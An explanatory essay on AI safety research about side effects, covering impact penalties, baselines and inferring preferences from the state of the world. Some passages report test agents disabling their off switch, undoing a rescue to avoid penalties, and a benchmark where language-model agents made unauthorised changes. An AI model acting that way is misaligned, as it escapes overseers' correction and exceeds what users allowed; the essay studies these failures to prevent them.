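# Learning safety concepts instead of defining them: side effects, constraints and corrigibility

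## What it means to learn one safety notion rather than all human values

An AI system can do damage while pursuing a goal, and AI safety researchers disagree about how to convey to it which damage matters. They can write a rule, have the system learn everything people value, or have it learn only a single safety notion, such as which changes to avoid or which limits people keep to. The usual example is a room with a vase in it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot takes that path and breaks the vase.

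The robot carried out its instruction correctly. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change a system makes to its surroundings that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the same point with a robot that knocks over a vase of water while moving a box across a room. Alice could add a penalty for broken vases, but as Amodei and colleagues note, the robot could cause many other kinds of disruption, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. No designer can be expected to list them all beforehand.

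### Why instructions leave so much out

Logic-based AI ran into a similar difficulty in the 1960s, called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two statements, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the two statements do not establish that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a third statement to rule this out, but then needs another for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. A hundred actions and a thousand properties require close to 100,000 statements, almost all of them trivial. Logicians more or less solved this technical problem by assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

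Shah and colleagues apply the problem to rewards, the scores that a system tries to maximise. A designer specifies what the system should do and easily forgets to specify what should stay the same. By default, any property left out of the reward counts for nothing, so a system that maximises the reward will destroy something very valuable if that saves a single step.

One solution is to give rewards a default too, by penalising every change that the task does not require. But "most things stay as they were" is true only after someone has chosen which properties count, a problem the logicians' solution did not address. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so by that definition switching off the fridge changes an astronomical number of particles at once. Stuart Armstrong makes the same point about the vase room in *Simplified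 preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. A robot that walks around the vase still disturbs the convection currents in the air, and the idea of change alone gives no reason to treat the vase as more important than the currents.

If reward functions are like contracts, better drafting will not close the gap either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People cannot think of every contingency, drafting takes effort, and some conditions cannot be described in a way that a court could verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect the same problems with reward functions and call their misspecification routine and largely unavoidable. Human contracts work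 anyway, because law and custom supply implied terms. A cleaner's contract does not mention vases, but to avoid breaking them the cleaner needs to know only the implied term that forbids it, which is much less than everything the client cares about.

Some side effects occur because the system lacks knowledge, even though its objective is fine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle whose objective is to not run into obstacles. It stops for birds because its model does not include the fact that edging forward would startle them away.

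*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested office equivalents of the vase example. It gave 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 tasks with email, calendar and ticket tools. One task was to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and adding a comment to the linked internal ticket counted as a side effect. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests inflate the second figure. The model should have responded to these with a question, so any change counted as a violation, yet the run passed the goal check automatically. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share falls to 4.1% of successful runs. The benchmark also measures only whether changes were authorised, not whether they caused harm. Even so, it found wide differences between models with similar success rates. DeepSeek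 V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

Two other papers from the same year directly test how agents handle what a request leaves unstated. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives coding agents underspecified instructions for tasks that are easy to complete but hard to complete safely. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) scores agents on requirements users don't state, such as checking that a backup exists before deleting something, and finds substantial room for improvement.

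### Rewards, features and a model of the person

Most of the methods for filling the gap share a small vocabulary. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action takes the system from one state to the next. A reward function scores states, and the system picks actions that bring a high total. A feature is a measured property of a state. In their vase room Shah and colleagues use the number of broken vases, whether the robot stands on a carpet, and whether it is at each of the doors. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

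reward(s) = θ₁ · f₁(s) + θ₂ · f₂(s) + …

Each f is a feature and each θ is its weight. As an invented example, suppose the robot acts for ten steps and earns one point for every step it spends at the purple door. The straight path earns 6 points and the detour around the vase earns 4, so if broken vases have weight zero, the robot goes straight. Now suppose each broken vase has a weight of −1 per step, and the straight path leaves the vase broken for eight steps. The straight path then totals 6 − 8 = −2, and the robot takes the detour. Any penalty above a quarter of a point per step would have the same effect, so in this room nobody needs to know exactly how much Alice values her vase.

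Unlike a weight, a constraint is a limit that behaviour must respect however much reward breaking it would bring. If the door were worth ten times as much, the straight path would earn 60 − 8 = 52 and the detour would earn 40, so the penalty would no longer protect the vase, but the constraint "the number of broken vases stays at zero" still would.

Where might the weights come from, if nobody writes them? Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the behaviour of someone assumed to be pursuing it. The inference needs a model of how people act on their preferences, and a model of perfect choice would break at the first slip. The common substitute is the Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better options with exponentially higher probability:

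P(action) ∝ exp(β · value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. With β at 1, the person chooses an option worth one point more than its only alternative 73% of the time, and one worth five points more 99% of the time, so small mistakes are much more common than large ones. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule by assuming that the person's choices are good enough on average and otherwise as random as possible.

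Suppose Alice walked to the door before the robot arrived, and went around the vase. If she did not care about the vase, the direct path was worth 6 points to her and the detour 4, so she would have taken the detour about 12% of the time. If she gave a broken vase the weight −1, the direct path was worth −2 and she would have taken the detour 99.8% of the time. After seeing this one walk, a robot that began with even odds between the two explanations should put about 89% on the second.

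If both paths cross equal amounts of carpet, the same walk gives the robot no information about carpets, because every carpet weight fits Alice's behaviour equally well. Researchers call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the data fit several answers with different implications. The robot also cannot learn to protect something for which it has no feature. If the designers had measured only carpets and doors, Alice's detour would have looked like a mistake.

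Demonstrations are one of several kinds of evidence about what people want. Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons, physical corrections and pressing an off switch as choices of the same form. A person who turns a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. Jeon and colleagues also count the state of the world as evidence, since shoes lined up at a front door show that someone arranged them. RLSP, the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, relies on this kind of evidence and infers Alice's preferences from the unbroken vase without having watched her walk around it.

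### Three routes, and what people still fix by hand

A definable proxy is a safety property written as an explicit rule or formula that stands in for what people care about. An example is relative reachability, which penalises a system for making other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking the vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so the penalty applies even though the formula does not mention vases. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) also uses a definable proxy, with a different formula. Such proxies are attractive because, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues, a general solution would let designers specify what a system should do without also listing what it should not.

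Value learning instead infers everything people want. Its ambitious form, which the essay sequence *Value Learning* examines, aims to give a system the correct utility function, a complete scoring of outcomes. Such a system would spare the vase for the right reason, but would break it when that was the better choice, for example to reach a fire.

The middle route is to learn one safety notion and leave the task to ordinary instructions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed "learn an impact regularizer" alongside "define an impact regularizer". They reasoned that side effects are more similar across jobs than the jobs themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. However, the boundary between this approach and value learning is not sharp. RLSP returns a weight for every feature, including those specific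 to Alice's own errands, and Shah and colleagues leave it to future work to separate "don't break vases" from "go to the black door".

Calling a notion "learned" also hides how much of it people settle before any learning starts.

| Method | Fixed by hand | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from the world's state | The features; a model of how the world changes; a model of the person and of how long they have been acting | The weight of each feature |
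| Learned impact penalty | The training tasks; the split between a task part and a side-effect part | The penalty itself, for reuse on new tasks |
| Constraints from demonstrations | Usually the task reward and the form a constraint may take; the assumption that demonstrators kept within the limits | Which limits they kept |
| Trained corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction and shutdown) | Who may correct the system; the examples or ratings used in training | How to respond to correction in cases the examples do not cover |

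Every method has an entry in the middle column. For the vase room, the entry is the decision to count broken vases, which is arguably the most important safety judgement in that example.

### What it would take to check a safety notion

Much of the appeal of a written rule is that people can check it. They can do so in three different ways, and a safety notion can pass one kind of check but fail another.

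People can read a formula such as relative reachability, although knowing the formula isn't enough to know what a capable system will do under it. They can also read learned weights when the features have names. In the vase room, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight and carpets a small positive one. The carpet weight was spurious and arose because paths to the door usually cross carpet. A person can spot such an error at once among a handful of named features. If the notion is spread across the parameters of a neural network, the error is harder to notice because carpets have no separate, labeled weight.

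*Task Success Is Not Enough* shows what it takes to test behaviour cleanly against a safety notion. For each task, its designers specified the changes that the user had authorised. A program replays the agent's changes and removes the authorised ones, and whatever remains, apart from a few bookkeeping entries, is a violation. Anyone can rerun the test and get the same verdict. However, somebody had to draw the boundary for all 47 task templates, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* describes the result as an auditable default, not a universally correct boundary. Learning a safety notion is supposed to spare people that work, but it also leaves them without a written boundary to test against. Shah and colleagues could score their robot because they had written the true reward that it was trying to recover. Outside such small worlds, testers have to rely on human judgement, case by case.

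A proof that a system satisfies a stated safety notion holds only within a stated model of the world. It can show that the system never breaks a vase in that model, but it can't show that vases were the right thing to protect. This is true whether the rule is learned or written by hand. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a learned penalty certified as safe on one task might be easier to establish as safe on others, but this was a hope they had not tested experimentally.

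The dispute over the middle route is whether a learned safety notion can keep enough of this checkability to be worth having, or whether it repeats the failures of value learning on a smaller scale. Those who want guarantees that don't depend on anyone's values tend to prefer written definitions. Researchers who already learn rewards from behaviour tend to prefer the middle route, because a definition that penalises every irreversible change also penalises the ones people want. Armstrong's position is between the two. He holds that no purely abstract definition of low impact can work, because it must capture some part of human values. But he also holds that this part is strictly easier to specify than the whole, since people of every political and moral persuasion agree that a low-impact robot should avoid breaking the vase and ignore the convection currents. In the comments on his essay,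 Rohin Shah disputed how much formality is needed. He argued that informal reasoning can justify confidence in a good outcome, though not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion.

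## The case for writing the definition down

A written definition of side effects lets designers protect Alice's vase without finding out anything about Alice. Alexander Turner, who devised one of the best-known definitions, argues that designers need a penalty for side effects mainly because their attempts to convey human values may fail. If they build the penalty from learned values, it can fail for the same reason.

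A wrong initial objective is also tolerable if designers can correct it later. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward, watch what the system does and revise the reward. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the next revision fixes the mistake, but no revision will undo the damage if the robot breaks expensive equipment. The penalty therefore only has to keep the right objective attainable until the designers find it, and doesn't have to encode that objective itself.

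A system could instead learn from human oversight, but in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) question how well what it learned would generalise. That depends on how varied the training situations are and how well the system applies what it learned to new ones, both of which are hard to measure. They expect a built-in penalty to be more robust, though they did not compare the two.

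### Low impact

Some goals are harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a powerful one. For example, the goal of filtering spam from one account is compatible with shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose to leave such goals as they are and subtract a penalty for impact of any kind:

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R measures impact and μ is the weight on impact. They put an upper bound on u so that success at the task can never outweigh an enormous impact.

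R compares the world in which the system comes on with the world in which it never does. The comparison needs some chance that the system stays off, so they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. Designers then choose millions or billions of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on makes to the probability of any combination of readings:

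R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X) |

V_w stands for the readings in world w, and X is the event that the signal gets through. Nobody has to care about the readings or define them carefully. The stock exchange figure, for example, can be whatever signal comes down a certain wire. The hope is that a system cannot gain much power without disturbing at least some of them.

Because the formula compares probabilities, it ignores accidents that nobody could foresee. Suppose the system makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because the breakfast included apricots. The effect is large, but it adds little to R because the system could not have predicted it.

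Armstrong and Levinstein say that such a system, if it worked, would be relatively transparent, since the task can be simple and the purpose of the penalty is clear. But they ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that a clever system might find a loophole. They also warn that people who keep patching an idea stop "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", though it may still be unsafe at that point.

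The same paper uses a related kind of written definition, a defined false belief, in which designers build a system to act as if some event will not occur. In one example, a laser could deflect an approaching asteroid. One low-impact system supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one. Each has an objective that counts only the worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so supplying the correct coordinate has almost no impact and the penalty allows it. In reality both systems are on, and the laser hits. Anyone who reads the objectives can see which event each system disregards. But if the systems were robots that could see each other, each would have to act on an assumption that its own observations contradicted. Armstrong and Levinstein expect that the robots' behaviour would then become undefined.

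### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define impact in a way that researchers can compute in a small world. They measure how easily the system can get from state s to state x, which they write as R(s; x). It is 1 if the system is already at x, falls as the number of steps grows, and is 0 if the system can never get there. Their penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability over all states:

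d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

The current state is s, the baseline state is s′, and |S| is the number of states. At each step the system receives the task reward minus β · d, where β is the weight of the penalty.

A room with two positions for the robot and a vase that is either intact or broken has four possible states. To keep the numbers simple, we ignore distance and count each state as 1 if the robot can reach it and 0 if it can't. A robot that has done nothing can reach all four states, but once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the two in which the vase is broken. Two of the four states have gone from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

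If the vase is replaced with a battery that is either charged or used up, there are still four states. Using the battery puts two of them out of reach, so the penalty is again 0.5, even if the owner wants the robot to use it. The formula doesn't distinguish a change the owner wants from the one Alice doesn't want. Shah and colleagues tested a version of this problem in one of their small worlds.

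Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to make the distinction. Their example is a robot that must break eggs to make an omelette. A constraint against irreversible change would forbid the omelette, whereas a penalty allows it if the reward is large enough. As an invented example, suppose that breaking the vase saves the robot time worth 2 points, that the omelette earns 50, and that each carries a one-off penalty of 0.5β. With any β between 4 and 100, the robot walks around the vase and still breaks the eggs. But if using the battery also gains only 2 points, no value of β makes the robot both use the battery and spare the vase.

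Relative reachability improves on an older rule based only on whether the system can return to its starting state. Under that rule, the first irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested both rules in a world where a robot must move a box to reach its goal. The robot can push the box into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Neither path lets the robot restore the exact starting state, so the older rule penalises both equally and the robot takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalises pushing the box into the corner more, because that puts more states out of reach, so the robot takes the longer path.

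### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure what the system could still achieve. Alongside the real task, designers give it a set of auxiliary reward functions, which it does not pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total it could go on to earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then did its best, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method, called attainable utility preservation, penalises any action that changes these totals:

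penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

new reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the result doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The weight λ has the same role as β above. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward per state, penalizing only losses.

The auxiliary rewards do not have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random in their experiments, and five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, as when going on a hike makes it slower to get to the airport. If these abilities were unrelated, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to discourage side effects.

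Because the formula is explicit, people can work out some of the behaviour on paper. In these worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the system can earn nothing more from any auxiliary reward. The penalty therefore equals the scale it is divided by, and reaching a goal worth 1 point earns only 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the system should never go to the goal, and Turner and colleagues found that it never did.

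The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the system from disabling its off switch. Suppose the system will soon be switched off if it does nothing. Once off, it cannot earn any reward, so disabling the switch increases what it could achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would allow this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains as well can interfere with desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

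### Choosing the baseline

Both penalties depend on the baseline that designers compare the present state with. The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well when only the robot changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail when other things change too. In their example, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the robot reduces its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

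Designers can instead compare the present with how things would be if the robot had never acted. The customer would still eat the sushi, so the robot has no reason to interfere. However, this inaction baseline creates a bad incentive when the task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

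Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at that step. Each change is then penalized only once, so the robot gains nothing by undoing the rescue. The comparison has to look several steps ahead, because a vase that a robot has just put on a belt is still intact. Off switches also require looking ahead. In one case that Turner and colleagues work through, the system can disable the switch now or a step later, so comparing single actions shows almost no difference between disabling it and waiting. With their usual discount rate, that comparison gives a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off gives 250.

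They tested these choices in five small worlds. The full penalty passed every test, and each change to it caused at least one failure.

| Change to the penalty | What the system then did |
|---|---|
| Starting state as baseline | Disabled the off switch; blocked a pallet that was already moving |
| Inaction baseline | Rescued the vase, then put it back on the belt |
| Penalty on losses only | Disabled the off switch |
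| No look-ahead | Disabled the off switch |

This is the best evidence that written definitions are easy to check. The researchers could change one part of the formula, rerun the tests and see which failure the change caused. But Krakovna and colleagues got a different result with the starting-state baseline in the off-switch world, where their systems left the switch alone. The penalty's weight, λ, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues' version also left the switch alone once λ was above 1, and Krakovna and colleagues used whichever weight scored best.

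The stepwise baseline has its own problems. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, add a case in which a robot opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that the vase will break by default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door behind it. They therefore recommend returning to the inaction baseline and suggest preventing offsetting with a task reward that continues for as long as the rescued vase is intact.

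### Shah's three aims

Rohin Shah objects that it is very hard for any formula to give designers all three things they want from the penalty, which are that it prevents catastrophe, lets the system do what people want, and doesn't depend on human values. In a comment on Turner's first essay about the method, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy all but one of the criteria Turner had listed. If the task reward is never more than 1, no action is worth that penalty, so it prevents catastrophe without depending on human values, but it also makes the system useless.

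Shah's underlying worry is that what counts as a catastrophe depends on what people value. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe. A penalty that ignores values would have to either allow AlphaGo in both that world and the real one or forbid it in both.

The conflict arises when choosing the penalty's weight. Shah fears that with either relative reachability or attainable utility preservation, a small weight will fail to prevent catastrophe and a large one will stop the system from doing what people want. He expects a weight in between to fail in both ways.

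Some relevant figures come from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, in which Turner and colleagues moved their method to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Computing relative reachability exactly would be hopeless there, because it compares every pair of states. They used a single auxiliary reward, which came from a small network trained on random exploration. The system earned points for building patterns of grey cells, and the side-effect score measured how much it disturbed existing green ones. On one of the tasks they varied the weight, raising it during training to the maximum shown here:

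| Maximum weight λ | Side-effect score | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4.25 | 31.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.19 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.1, the penalty removes nearly half of the side effects with almost no loss of reward, which is better than Shah's argument would suggest. At 0.5, the system loses about 60% of its reward and still causes almost a quarter of the original side effects, which is the kind of double failure he describes. At 5, it stops moving. The results cover only one task, and a disturbed pattern of cells is not a catastrophe, but none of these weights eliminated side effects while keeping the system useful.

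### How the defenders reply

One reply is that designers can find a good weight by trial, starting from the safe end of the range. Turner and colleagues suggest beginning with a large λ and lowering it until the system does something useful. A later essay, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reports experimental support for a similar procedure that raises the permitted impact in small steps. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use the highest β that still lets the system complete its task. In earlier experiments they had picked the weight that did best on a hidden score of the designer's true preferences. The newer rule is an advance because it does not require anyone to know what the side effects are.

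Armstrong and Levinstein had already explained why such a search may be unsafe. Designers might lower the weight a million times while the system does nothing, and the next reduction might skip the useful range and make the system dangerous. There may even be no useful range. If people notice that a powerful system has done anything, the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI, so any action might count as high impact. Tests in small worlds cannot settle whether a useful range exists, because those worlds contain no people who could react to the system's actions.

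Turner answers the AlphaGo problem by defining catastrophe without referring to any particular values, as an outcome that leaves people unable to get what they want, whatever that is. He conjectures that systems with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because power is useful for almost any goal. If he is right, a penalty on gaining power would prevent catastrophe without a model of human values. He also expects most realistic tasks to have good solutions that don't require undue power. But his argument is about an ideal penalty on power, which the formula with random auxiliary rewards only approximates. Turner has also said, with low confidence, that designers may not be able to get large effects from a system without relying on either human values or a prior description of the world. He saw attainable utility preservation as a way to get small good effects, so his position is closer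 to Shah's than their exchanges suggest.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper changes the justification for the penalty. Side effects matter, they argue, because people may want the system to do something else later in the same place. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. So they give the system a bonus for every task it could still complete afterwards. Leaving out a factor that spreads the bonus over time, it is:

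bonus = β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that future task i comes up. Task i would take nᵢ steps from the present state and n′ᵢ steps if the system had done nothing so far. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so slower tasks add less to the bonus. Because the formula uses the larger of the two step counts, the system gets no extra credit for preserving a task that would otherwise have become impossible. It therefore has no reason to save the sushi in the restaurant. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in worlds without chance events, the bonus never rewards interference and creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

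The exact version caused no side effects or interference in any of the four small worlds where it could run. It ran out of memory in the hardest world, where a robot collects three coins from among three boxes. A neural network approximation reduced the average there from 3 side effects per episode to 1.04.

The new formula can also use information about what people want. Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible goal as equally likely, which brings back the battery problem. But if only one future task in ten needs a charged battery, the penalty for using the battery, again ignoring distance, is 0.1 before β is applied. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5, so a suitable β will allow the system to use the battery but prevent it from breaking the vase. Someone has to supply the one-in-ten probability, which depends on what the owner will want. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that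 a system could learn these probabilities from human feedback.

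## The case for inferring aversion to side effects from the state of the world

Asking people what they will want takes up their time, but a robot can infer some of their preferences from the state of the room it is in. Alice has been walking around that room for a while. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now, so an intact vase is evidence that she took care. Shah and colleagues built RLSP to use this kind of evidence. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) say the evidence takes almost no extra effort to collect, because people produce it just by acting in the place where the robot will work.

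### Effort as evidence

People who come across a house of cards know not to knock it down, even if nobody has told them. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) explains that they know this because someone must have built the house, and nobody would have put in so much effort without caring about the result.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) applies the same reasoning to a robot waiter that earns a point for every dish it serves. Nothing in that reward discourages it from tracking dirt across a clean dining room floor, so it may do so in its hurry to serve more dishes. But the clean floor suggests that the owners want it clean. If they wanted it dirty, they would have dirtied it, and if they didn't care, someone would have walked in with dirty shoes sooner or later. Dust on a vase is much less informative, because it settles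 without anyone's effort and is compatible with almost any preference.

Doing nothing is an attractive baseline because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes will make things worse. This justifies protecting what people have arranged, but an impact penalty protects everything else too. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a robot that is asked for coffee and goes out to buy it, because making it at home would affect the water and the coffee maker.

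### Two routes to a door

An invented example shows how much a robot can learn from one vase. Alice walked to a door once, before the robot arrived. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes 6 steps and leaves it intact. She loses 1 point per step. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose an option as one worth 2 points less. The robot sees only the vase and considers three possibilities for how Alice feels about it.

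| Alice's attitude to breaking the vase | Value of direct route | Value of detour | Chance that the vase is intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| It costs her 5 points | −9 | −6 | 0.95 |
| She is indifferent | −4 | −6 | 0.12 |
| It earns her 5 points | +1 | −6 | 0.001 |

The vase is about 8 times as likely to be intact if Alice cares about it (0.95) as if she is indifferent to it (0.12), and finding it intact almost rules out the possibility that she wanted it broken. The robot would have learned no more by watching her take the detour, because in this room only the detour leaves the vase intact.

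The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the vase was to avoid. With a second six-step detour, an indifferent Alice would miss the vase 21% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 4.6 to 1. With only the original detour, but three trips and an independent choice of route each time, the ratio would rise to about 500 to 1. If no route passes the vase, it stays intact whether or not she cares about it, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the robot learns nothing.

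The intact vase is also weak evidence of how much Alice cares about it. She would take the detour 95% of the time if breaking the vase lost her 5 points, and almost every time if it lost her 50. An intact vase is therefore only 1.05 times as likely under the larger penalty as under the smaller one.

### How RLSP infers a reward

RLSP makes this comparison for every past that could have led to the present. It assumes the robot knows how each action changes the world, which features matter and how many steps Alice has been acting. The robot also needs to know her starting state, or at least how likely each possible starting state is.

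In principle, the robot could take every possible reward function, simulate what Alice would have done if it were hers, and keep those that tend to produce the observed state. There are far too many reward functions for that. Shah and colleagues instead write down the probability of the observed state, s₀, for any given set of feature weights θ:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over pasts ending in s₀ of p(past | θ)

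The probability of a single history is the probability of its starting state multiplied, at each step, by the probability that Alice chose the action she took and the probability that this action led to the next state. Only the probabilities of her choices depend on θ. Jeon and colleagues later also treated an observed state as standing for all the histories that end in it.

RLSP then searches for the weights that make the observed state most probable. It starts with some weights, works out which small change would raise the probability fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change, called the gradient, is a weighted sum over pasts:

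∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over pasts of p(past | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The first factor is the probability that this past is the one that happened, given what the robot sees and the current weights. The second is the change in θ that would make this particular past more likely. In a world without chance events, it comes down to a subtraction:

∇ ln p(past | θ) = features along the past − features expected under θ

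The expected features are the ones Alice would accumulate on average from the same starting state if θ were her reward. If the past contains fewer broken vases than expected, the weight on broken vases goes down.

In the example with two routes, the detour is the only past consistent with an intact vase, and it involves no broken vases. If the weight on broken vases starts at zero, the model's expected number of broken vases is 0.88. The gradient is 0 − 0.88 = −0.88, so RLSP lowers the weight. Once the weight reaches −5, the expected number is only 0.05 and the gradient is close to zero.

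It never reaches zero, because a lower weight always makes the intact vase slightly more probable. A prior on the weights stops them from falling forever. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that gives large weights a low probability before the robot has seen anything. In the two-route room, a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gives broken vases a weight of about −0.8, while a standard deviation of 10 gives about −5. If avoiding the vase takes the same two extra steps, the robot will avoid it with a weight of −5 but not with −0.8. The robot can infer from the intact vase that the weight should be negative, but whether it acts on that weight depends on the standard deviation the designers chose.

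Suppose Alice knocks the vase off a table and it happens to survive. She did not know that it would survive, so its survival shouldn't count as evidence that she cared about it. The full gradient corrects for chance events like this with an extra term that gives less credit to the outcome that occurred and more to the outcomes that could have occurred instead.

Even in a small room, Alice could have acted in too many ways to list, since five possible actions over ten steps already give almost ten million sequences. RLSP instead moves forward one step at a time and updates, for each state, the probability that Alice is there and the combined gradient of all the sequences that lead there. This is practical in a gridworld, a toy environment laid out in squares. Anything larger needs learned features and learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time, which Lindner and colleagues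 added in a later version, Deep RLSP.

Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many possible reward functions to show which weights remain uncertain. A robot could use this information to decide what to ask Alice. In their initial experiments, this version was slower and noisier than RLSP, and they did not test it further.

### Combining the inferred reward with the task

A robot that maximised only the inferred reward would probably stand still. RLSP assumes that Alice was steering towards the state that the robot finds, so that state is likely to score highest. Shah and colleagues therefore add the task back in:

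θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

θ_Alice contains the inferred weights and θ_spec contains the weights that the designer specified for the task. Here λ multiplies the task, whereas in attainable utility preservation it multiplied the penalty, so in this formula a larger λ makes the robot less careful. With a weight of −5 on the vase and two extra steps to avoid it, the robot takes the detour if λ is 1, because the detour costs only 2 points. If λ is 3, the detour costs 6 points and the robot breaks the vase.

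So designers still have to find a good weight, as they do with an impact penalty. But unlike relative reachability, RLSP can give batteries and vases different weights.

The two rewards will often conflict, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward does not favour tidying it, even if she has asked the robot to tidy. Shah and colleagues also tried combining the rewards by having the robot first assume that Alice's own reward is close to the one she specified, then adjust it to fit the room. They point out that this assumption is predictably wrong, because Alice specified the task to change the state she had been maintaining. In their tests the two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that simply adding the two rewards was slightly more robust.

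### Results in the gridworlds

Shah and colleagues built five gridworlds, one with an easy and a hard version. They scored the robot on a true reward, which usually included something the specified reward left out. They compared RLSP with three other methods: following the specified reward alone, adding a penalty for any change in the features, and using relative reachability with an inaction baseline. They tuned λ for every method. In these tests, the robot knew where Alice had started.

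| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
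| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

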